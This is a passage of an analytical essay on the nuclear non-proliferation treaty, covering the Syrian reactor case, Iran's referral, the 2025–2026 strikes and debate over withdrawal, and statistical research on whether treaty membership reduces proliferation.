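In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force in March to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first bombs, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of better relations and then attacked it. North Korea repeated the point after its nuclear test in January 2016, naming Saddam as well as Gaddafi. In 2018, when Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as the model for North Korea's disarmament, its officials reacted furiously, and Trump briefly cancelled his first summit with Kim.

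The comparison has weaknesses. Gaddafi gave up parts rather than a bomb, and with Khan's network broken he might well not have had one by 2011. A nuclear weapon would also have been little use against an uprising at home. North Korea had tested two devices before Gaddafi fell, so his fall can only have confirmed a choice North Korea had already made. Still, NATO would surely have been more hesitant to bomb a nuclear-armed state. Washington and London had promised Gaddafi normal relations but not protection, and a government asked to follow his example has good reason to take that into account.

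### Syria's reactor

In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials dated nuclear contacts between Syria and North Korea to about 1997, and the start of the reactor's construction to 2001. By 2005 they suspected a project in the eastern province of Deir al-Zour. Satellite images showed a large building near the Euphrates, but Syria had hidden its shape behind false walls and a false roof. The proof came in March 2007, when, Makovsky reports, Israeli agents broke into the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief, who was in the city for a meeting of the IAEA Board, and copied about three dozen photographs of the building's interior. The photographs showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

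The Americans judged it similar in size too. At Yongbyon's estimated output, it would have made one significant quantity of plutonium every 21 months. It had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. But the CIA could not find a reprocessing plant or work on a warhead, so it had only "low confidence" that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. After the mistakes over Iraq, President George W. Bush would not attack on that basis. He proposed an ultimatum to Syria to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, feared that Syria would stall until the reactor was running and too dangerous to bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed it just after midnight on 6 September 2007.

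Israel and the United States did not tell the IAEA what they knew about the Syrian reactor until April 2008. By then Syria had blown up and buried the remains. Arms Control Today's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* notes that foreign governments said almost nothing about the strike, in contrast to the outcry over Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israeli and American silence partly explains the difference.

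### The finding of 2011

Syria let inspectors visit in June 2008, and they found uranium particles. Syria then refused further access and insisted the building had not been nuclear. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and on 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance. The resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), rests partly on Syria's failure to supply the reactor's design, as the stricter 1992 rule required. The old 180-day rule would have required Syria to report the reactor only in the last months of a six-year project.

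The vote to send Syria's case to the UN was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. According to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, diplomats from abstaining states objected to acting on a finding of "very likely" and to the agency's reliance on other governments' intelligence. The agency never called for a special inspection. Heinonen, who had led the investigation until 2010, thought that one would have been a logical step and that a Syrian refusal would have strengthened the case.

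The Security Council heard a briefing on 14 July but took no action. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten peace. Security Council Report's *Briefing by the IAEA* (2011) adds that some members critical of Syria wanted to keep the nuclear issue separate from the government's crackdown on protesters, over which the Council was already deadlocked. A Carnegie Endowment (2011) commentary attributes Russia's vote partly to NATO's support for regime change in Libya, then in its third month.

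Russia's argument had some force, since the reactor was gone. But nobody knew where its fuel was.

### What inspectors found after Assad

The fuel turned up fifteen years later. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government promised inspectors unrestricted access. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government told the IAEA about an undeclared store in a letter of 17 July 2026, after Israel had threatened to bomb the site if nobody secured it. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, not the yellowcake (a refined uranium ore) described in early reports.

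About 55 tonnes of it was in 8,808 fuel rods, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* ("IAEA closes Syria's nuclear file"). North Korea's similar reactor held about 8,000 rods, so Syria apparently had a full first load of fuel. Israel's strike had stopped the reactor, but its fuel stayed hidden in Syria for almost 19 years.

The agency's report of 1 September confirmed that the building was a reactor and that Syria had made the fuel itself. It also linked another site to "planned reprocessing activities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). This partly fills the gap in evidence behind the CIA's "low confidence" in 2007. Grossi called the reactor very efficient at producing bomb material but said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, *Syrian nuclear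 reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). No evidence of warhead work has appeared.

On 9 September the Board unanimously ended the 2011 finding, on a proposal from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The finding had not made Assad cooperate seriously, but it kept the case on the Board's agenda for 15 years and gave a new government that wanted foreign goodwill a specific problem to resolve. Arab News' *Syria urges UN for protection against Israeli attacks* reports that Syria's UN envoy has since cited the finding's removal as proof of a break with the past, while complaining that Israel bombed Syria on the day Grossi visited.

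Britain backed the closure but wants to know where the material came from. Its statement to the Board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), also urges Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force, as the Board asked Assad's government to do in 2011.

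## Why is Iran still a member after being found in breach and bombed?

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. By then, Israel and the United States had attacked Iran in two wars and wrecked its enrichment plants in the first. Iran has still not given notice that it will withdraw from the treaty. Threatening to leave seems more useful to it than leaving, and it already keeps inspectors out of the places they most want to see.

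### Natanz and the first referral

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. Iran had declared neither, but it could argue that it did not have to yet, because it still followed the old 180-day rule that had let Iraq build Tarmiya unreported.

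The clearer breaches concerned nuclear material. Iran had imported natural uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, tested centrifuges with uranium gas, and separated a small amount of plutonium. Its first centrifuge designs came from A. Q. Khan's network, as Libya's did.

Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with France, Germany and Britain, which kept the case away from the Security Council for more than two years. It restarted uranium processing in August 2005. The Board found it in non-compliance the next month and reported it to the Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, this time with Russia and China in favour. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed sanctions when it refused. In 2009 Western leaders revealed a second enrichment plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, and in 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent.

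Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, but found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

### The 2015 deal and how it came apart

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted limits that the NPT does not contain, and the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions. The table compares the main limits with Iran's position just before the first war. The figures for June 2025 are estimates.

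| | Limit in the 2015 deal | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67 per cent, for 15 years | 60 per cent |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg as gas, or about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years | About 9,900 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest model enriching, all at Natanz, for 10 years | Roughly 20,000 installed, many of newer models |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol, plus extra monitoring | Additional Protocol not applied since February 2021 |
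| Breakout time | About a year | Probably less than a week, according to American military intelligence |

The centrifuge limit accounts for most of that year. Iran's oldest model does roughly 0.9 SWU of enrichment work a year, so the 5,060 permitted could do about 4,550. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, or 14 months' work. Iran could have saved some of that time by starting from its permitted stock, but the stock held only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

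The negotiators also found a way round the veto. If any participant complained to the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could veto such a resolution, but that would only bring the sanctions back. Diplomats called the procedure "snapback", and it was due to lapse on 18 October 2025.

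Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year for European governments to make up the lost trade, but they could not. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. That April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

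Enriching uranium to 60 per cent under inspection did not in itself breach the NPT. But Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state doing so, and it had no obvious civilian use for so much of the material.

### June 2025

The second finding of non-compliance concerned traces of old uranium that inspectors had found at sites Iran had never declared. They spent years asking Iran for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to give one was non-compliance. The Board did not yet report the case to the Council, because that required a further resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran responded to the vote by announcing that it had another enrichment site in a secure place.

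Israel started bombing the day after the vote. On 22 June American aircraft dropped heavy penetrating bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex near Isfahan. A ceasefire took hold two days later. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attack. Despite the timing, the vote is unlikely to have caused the war, because Israel had been planning for months.

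The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but it is unclear whether they destroyed the uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each.

If Iran enriched the whole stock to 90 per cent and left waste at 20 per cent, it would get about 252 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or nine significant quantities. This would take some 560 SWU, which 170 centrifuges at 5 SWU a year each would complete in about eight months.

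Inspectors therefore have reason to worry about even a small plant they cannot find. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the underground enrichment plant that Iran had revealed near Isfahan in 2025 was, or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency has said it believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is still at one site, The Straits Times reported. That would be nearly five significant quantities.

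### Cairo, and the return of sanctions

On 2 July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law requires inspectors to get approval from the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's security policy. The last inspectors left within days, though a few later returned to undamaged sites.

On 28 August, France, Germany and Britain started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, including reports on the bombed sites and the uranium. Iran had warned that any new measures against it would end the arrangement. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed in the Security Council, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Inspectors had gained no access to the bombed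 sites under the Cairo arrangement when Iran formally ended it in November, after the IAEA Board demanded a prompt account of the uranium stock.

Iran maintains that the restored sanctions have no legal force. In a letter of 2 December 2026, its envoy to the UN argued that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025, along with everything based on it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). But the resolution was to expire on that date only if the old sanctions had not already returned, and by the Western account they had returned three weeks earlier. Iran's better argument, which Russia and China share, is that the three European governments had no right to start the procedure because they had failed to keep their own side of the deal.

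### Did the second war hit nuclear sites?

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 1 April, the White House listed preventing Iran from ever acquiring a nuclear weapon among its war aims, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026).

The attackers hit nuclear sites again in the new war, though the confirmed damage is small. Hürriyet Daily News reports these strikes, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) mentions only those of June 2025. On 2 March the IAEA said that Natanz had escaped damage, but it withdrew the statement a day later, according to TRT World's *IAEA reverses stance, confirms damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2026). Daily Maverick (2026) reported that newer satellite images showed damage to the entrance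 buildings of the underground plant but no further damage to the plant itself, which the 2025 strikes had already crippled.

Iranian accounts go further. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, from the spring, reports one strike on Natanz and at least three times that projectiles landed near the Bushehr power plant. In July, Iran said American strikes had targeted Darkhovin, a power plant under construction in the south-west, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026).

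The Darkhovin claim came after a truce. On 18 June the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Grossi expected inspectors to return to the enrichment sites under the memorandum (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an agreement.

### The referral and the argument over access

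The September 2026 referral passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against this one and said in a joint statement with Iran that it had no legal basis. In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Council has taken no action on the referral.

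The IAEA's report of 13 November had little new information because its inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. For lack of evidence, the agency could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material, but it did not find that Iran had. It acknowledged that attacks on inspected sites had created an unprecedented situation and suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

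Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In September its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reported. The United States, Britain, France and Germany responded in November by citing Grossi's account that there was no technical obstacle. Najafi also argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand to see attacked sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

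Nothing in the treaty or in Iran's safeguards agreement makes inspection depend on a condemnation, so Eslami's condition has no legal basis. Iran's mission in Vienna has a more serious worry, that an enemy could use inspectors' information to choose targets. Two governments that might do so are still threatening Iran, and one of them sits on the Board. The agency could meet some of that concern by restricting who sees the details. But Iran also wants something in return for access to the sites. Pezeshkian said in September that it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

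### The exit bills

In late March 2026, a month into the war, Iranian lawmakers filed a bill under a "triple-urgency" procedure meant to speed it through parliament. It would declare Iran's exit from the NPT, repeal the 2015 law implementing the nuclear deal, and endorse new partnerships on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly states such as BRICS members. Malek Shariati, a lawmaker from Tehran, defended the bill by citing the treaty's withdrawal clause. Iran could probably use that clause even if it were in breach.

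Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security committee, called continued membership "meaningless", arguing that the treaty had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it from repeated attacks by nuclear powers. He asked why the West should object when the United States had left more than 60 international organisations and conventions. He added that Iran's policy of not pursuing nuclear weapons had not changed. By October he was saying that ten bills to leave the treaty were under review, according to an article in *Middle East Policy* by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat.

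Support for leaving has spread beyond parliament. Mousavian reports that in September 32 former officials from two conservative governments called for immediate withdrawal, and one lawmaker called for a nuclear test as soon as possible. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint and oversee the supreme leader, called studying withdrawal, revising the defence doctrine and building deterrence "unavoidable necessities", according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. But it left the decision to the new leader by telling officials to follow his guidance. He is Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom the Assembly had elected in March to succeed his father, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). He has the final say over whatever the Supreme National Security Council decides, according to Naharnet's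 *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, confirmed on 23 November that parliament was waiting for that decision, according to TASS. The foreign ministry said the same day that it had not received a decision.

In his latest statement, at the Doha Forum on 5 December, Araghchi said that Iran was still a member, had not changed its nuclear doctrine and was not considering withdrawal, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). He also said that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear programme, and that whether to change the doctrine was a legitimate question which the government was trying to answer. Ghanem (2026), in *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, read the speech as a hint that the doctrine might change. The speech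 was also an offer, since Araghchi hoped for a negotiated settlement that would let Iran remain a committed member.

### Why it has stayed

Membership places little burden on Iran at present. Withdrawal would end its safeguards agreement, but Iran already refuses the most important inspections. The missing uranium may give it a weak deterrent, because no enemy can be sure where all of it is. Iran's known enrichment plants are in ruins, so it could not quickly use the legal freedom it would gain by leaving.

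Fear of more strikes is probably the strongest reason Iran has stayed. Mousavian argues that if Iran left the treaty and started on a bomb, it would lose legal and diplomatic protection and be exposed to attack before it had a credible deterrent. His argument is plausible because Iran would have to recover the uranium from bombed sites monitored by satellite, enrich it further, turn it into metal and build a device, and one device might not be enough to deter anyone. Iran could in theory leave the treaty without starting on a bomb, as the lawmakers propose, but Israel and the United States would be unlikely to believe that this was its plan, since North Korea also said in 2003 that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

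Iran also has a reason to stay because Russia and China can defend a member in a dispute over inspections more easily than a state that has left. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has called the treaty the cornerstone of non-proliferation and said that Russia has no interest in an Iranian exit, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda. Russia also supplies the fuel for the Bushehr nuclear plant. Asked whether Iran needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its doctrine, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Tehran consults both but decides for itself, Sputnik reported. Russian and Chinese support did not stop the sanctions returning or prevent either war, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

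Iran can also use the threat of withdrawal as leverage only while it remains a member. In September the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that the decision on withdrawal would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In the same interview he listed Iran's terms for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the American naval blockade. He has also said that Iran might leave if attacks resumed.

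But Iran has made such threats before. In January 2020 its then foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave the treaty if European governments sent its case to the Security Council. They did so in 2025 and the Board did so in 2026, but Iran stayed in the treaty. Before the September vote Iran promised to retaliate, yet its mission's first response did not mention retaliation. Each threat that Iran doesn't carry out makes the next one easier to ignore, which may be why those who want to leave are growing impatient.

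Religious doctrine explains less of Iran's continued membership. Ali Khamenei issued a ruling that nuclear weapons are forbidden, and Mohsen Rezaei says that Iran is still committed to it. Baghaei cites the ruling, along with the right to peaceful nuclear energy, among the reasons for membership, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*. The ruling may well have discouraged open work on a bomb, but it does not forbid leaving a treaty, and Khamenei's successor could reinterpret it. Khamenei was also already supreme leader during the weapons-related work that the IAEA dates to before 2004.

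### Two readings of the strikes

The strikes can be seen as enforcement. On this view, the treaty's procedures had failed, Iran was in breach and held far more highly enriched uranium than it could put to civilian use, and two governments acted when the Security Council would not. The White House statement fits this reading, and The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues it explicitly, attributing the air strikes to Iran's stockpile and its refusal to account for it.

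In 2025, inspectors were verifying Iran's declared stockpile until Israel attacked, and Iran refused them access only afterwards. The IAEA Board's finding of breach on 12 June concerned old uranium traces at other sites. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon, though they also called its stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a state without one. The NPT gives no member the right to use force, and the Security Council had not authorised any. The strikes also worked poorly as enforcement, because they ruined the enrichment plants but the IAEA lost track of the uranium enriched there.

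Iranian lawmakers see the strikes as proof that membership does not protect a state from attack. It did not protect Iran, but the treaty never promised to defend its members. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against members that meet their non-proliferation obligations, but that promise does not cover conventional bombs or, arguably, a state in breach. Iran had also weakened whatever reassurance its membership could give by initially hiding Natanz and Fordow and by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol in 2021.

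Still, both plants were declared and under inspection when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was also under inspection, in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2025 the United States could veto any such resolution.

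## Does joining the treaty make a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons in 2026, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. In March 1963, when four states had them, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25.

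The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome is weak evidence for the NPT. He was arguing for a test ban in 1963, five years before the NPT opened for signature, and describing what might happen "unless we are successful". The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that August, so he partly got what he wanted. The forecast had also failed before the NPT could have done much. When the NPT took effect in March 1970, five states had tested nuclear weapons and Israel probably had untested ones, so there were five or six nuclear-armed states instead of the ten he had forecast. Either something else was already slowing the spread or the forecast had been too gloomy from the start.

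A better argument rests on the members' record. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, emphasizes that only North Korea has left the treaty and that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Optimists attribute this partly to inspections, which make each member less uncertain about what the others are doing and make cheating riskier.

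But the record would look much the same if most members had never wanted a bomb.

### The selection effect

Suppose that 20 of 160 states want nuclear weapons when a treaty opens for signature. Most of the other states join, since they give up little by doing so, and half of the 20 join too. Suppose also that the treaty doesn't change any state's behaviour.

| | Want the bomb | Do not want it | Total | Share seeking it |
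|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 130 | 140 | 7 per cent |
| Non-members | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 per cent |

Non-members are seven times as likely as members to seek nuclear weapons, although the treaty has had no effect. This is a selection effect, which arises when the states that join a treaty are those that would have complied anyway.

Comparing similar states would solve this problem only if researchers could observe the similarity that matters. Suppose they can see which states have a dangerous rival. There are 40 of these, including 16 of the 20 states that want the bomb. If states join at the same rates as before, 30 of the 40 are members. Eight of those 30 members want the bomb (27 per cent), as do eight of the ten non-members (80 per cent). Among the 120 states without a rival, about 2 per cent of members and 20 per cent of non-members want it. The treaty still has no effect in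 this invented world, but it appears to have a large one in both groups because having a rival is only a rough guide to what a government wants.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares measuring a treaty's effect to running a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Sick people take it and healthy people do not, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the disease. The states that join the NPT are mostly those with little interest in nuclear weapons, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

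Selection can also make the treaty look less effective than it is. North Korea joined because it wanted Soviet reactors, and other governments might join to get technology or to hide a secret weapons programme. Overall, selection probably still exaggerates the treaty's effect, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons are far more numerous, but the size of the bias cannot be assumed.

### What the studies of the NPT found

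Thirteen statistical studies had tested the link between the NPT and the spread of nuclear weapons by 2016. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Most of the studies examined the causes of proliferation in general, such as rivalries, military disputes and imported technology, and treaty membership was one factor among several.

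*Leaders and Laggards*, a 2004 working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, examines why states sign the treaty and includes security concerns in its explanation. Such concerns make the treaty's effect harder to measure, because a threatened state has more reason both to stay out of the treaty and to want a bomb. The paper does not estimate how much the treaty affected states after they signed.

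States also seem more willing to forgo nuclear weapons when they expect others to do the same. Switzerland and Australia, for example, hesitated before ratifying the treaty. If this pattern holds, joining late may reflect doubts about the treaty more than a desire for weapons, and the date a state joined is a poor measure of its nuclear ambitions.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) analysed having a weapons programme separately from possessing a weapon, because different factors may matter at each stage. They used data on states' capacity to make nuclear weapons and on their security, politics and economies. NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but the treaty did not appear to have reduced proliferation across the international system.

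Those two results are consistent if the treaty mainly separated states that wanted nuclear weapons from states that did not. Members would then look restrained, while the number of programmes in the world stayed about the same. The results are also consistent if the treaty restrained its members while other pressures pushed the total up. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it controls for measurable characteristics of states but not for their leaders' private intentions.

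Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT, given its characteristics. They then matched member cases with non-member cases that looked nearly the same, which gave them a control group of states that might well have joined but had not, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

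The estimated chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, or roughly five-sixths lower. CSIS calls these estimates the most credible statistical answer so far.

The answer still depends on how well the matching captured what governments wanted, and Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that it was imperfect. Whether a government wants a bomb is the most important variable, and the one states try hardest to conceal. Their sensitivity tests suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. That is more reassuring about the direction of the effect than about its size, since a smaller hidden factor could still shrink the estimate a good deal. In the invented example above, a hidden factor produced a sevenfold gap even though the treaty had no effect. That factor was as large as it could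 be, but a government's wish for a bomb is a large factor in real life too.

The NPT has 186 non-nuclear-weapon members if North Korea counts. At 1.14 per cent, the estimated rate under the treaty, about two of them would be seeking a bomb in a typical year, which is believable. Without the treaty, at 6.65 per cent, about twelve would be. That is hard to accept when most members are small or poor states with no nuclear industry, or rich ones that have never shown an interest. The estimate makes more sense for the matched states, where the choice was more open, than for the typical member.

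### Do treaties constrain states, or only sort them?

Researchers have the same dispute about treaties of every kind. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states mostly keep their treaties, with little need for enforcement. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that compliance was common but rejected the conclusion that enforcement mattered little. They argued that states often comply because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. On this view, we can learn little from a high rate of compliance without knowing how much the treaty demanded.

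Only eight of the NPT's 186 members have had a safeguards case before the IAEA's Board, so about 96 per cent have not. Most of those states had no plans to build nuclear weapons, so complying required little of them. The treaty required more of South Korea and Sweden in the 1960s and 1970s, because both had looked into nuclear weapons. A compliance rate for the whole membership therefore mostly reflects states that found it easy to comply.

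von Stein put the argument to a statistical test, using a different treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and the others did so in 76 per cent.

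An earlier study by Beth Simmons, which controlled for economic conditions, found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. But the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before they signed, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent, which is too early for signing to explain the drop. In those four years they already behaved like countries that had signed.

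To separate the two influences, the new analysis estimated the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together. In simplified form, with X for everything researchers can measure and T equal to 1 for a country that has signed:

- tendency to sign = aX + μ
- tendency to restrict = bX + cT + ε

Here c is the treaty's own effect, and μ and ε are factors the researchers cannot observe. An ordinary analysis estimates c correctly only if μ and ε are unrelated. If a government's private commitment to open markets makes it more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, the two are negatively correlated, and the analysis counts the effect of the government's preferences as part of the treaty's effect. The estimated correlation was −0.53 among signatories. It was also negative among non-signatories, but too uncertain to rely on.

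After adjusting for which countries chose to sign Article VIII of the IMF's agreement, the model estimated that signing cut the chance of payment restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them. The effect had almost vanished by the second year, when the ordinary method put it at 23 points. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the apparent effect, depending on the year. On this evidence, Article VIII mainly identified countries that had already changed their policies, because the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had done so.

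Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of one does not count against the other. They also objected that the new method relied on strong assumptions about unmeasured factors, and argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. They are surely right that a treaty can do both. The statistical dispute is harder to settle, because any correction for unmeasured factors has to make assumptions about them.

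The Article VIII findings may apply only partly to the NPT. The IMF could see whether a country was restricting payments and generally kept out those that were. The NPT has no such test, since states join first and agree on inspections later, as Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea all did. The NPT therefore probably screens states less well than Article VIII did, which leaves more room for it to change its members' behaviour. But fear for a country's survival is a stronger motive than any in currency policy, so a promise may do less to restrain a state that feels it.

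### Treaties in general

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the widest comparison in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. About 82 gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

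This is weaker evidence against the NPT than it sounds. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to show an effect. The analysis also converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far a finding stands out from chance. A large effect can score poorly on that scale when it comes from only a few countries, and proliferation studies have few cases. An average across security treaties is also a poor guide to any one of them.

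Outside trade and finance, the team found that the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. But ABC 17 News reported that none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had an enforcement mechanism, and only two of the five environmental treaties did. The evidence that enforcement would help a security treaty therefore comes from only two environmental agreements. The NPT has no penalties of its own, so it would belong to the group with weaker results.

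Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects in studies that measured behaviour from signing than in those that started at ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating a treaty changes governments' attitudes. Selection could also explain the difference, since payment restrictions fell before countries accepted Article VIII. Governments may sign treaties just after changing policy for their own reasons, in which case studies would wrongly credit the treaty with the change.

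### Few cases and one treaty

Statistical studies of nuclear weapons rely on very few events, and researchers often disagree about when those events happened. They may date the start of Iraq's programme to the 1970s or, if they think Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor provoked it, to 1981. Some would count North Korea as joining the NPT with a weapons programme under way, and others as starting one after it joined. CSIS notes that small changes like these can alter a study's substantive findings.

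A rough calculation shows how fragile the numbers are. Five members, Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria, appear to have been working towards a weapon, but none built a bomb as a member. Of the six states that did sensitive nuclear work outside the treaty, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs, while Argentina and Brazil did not. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991.

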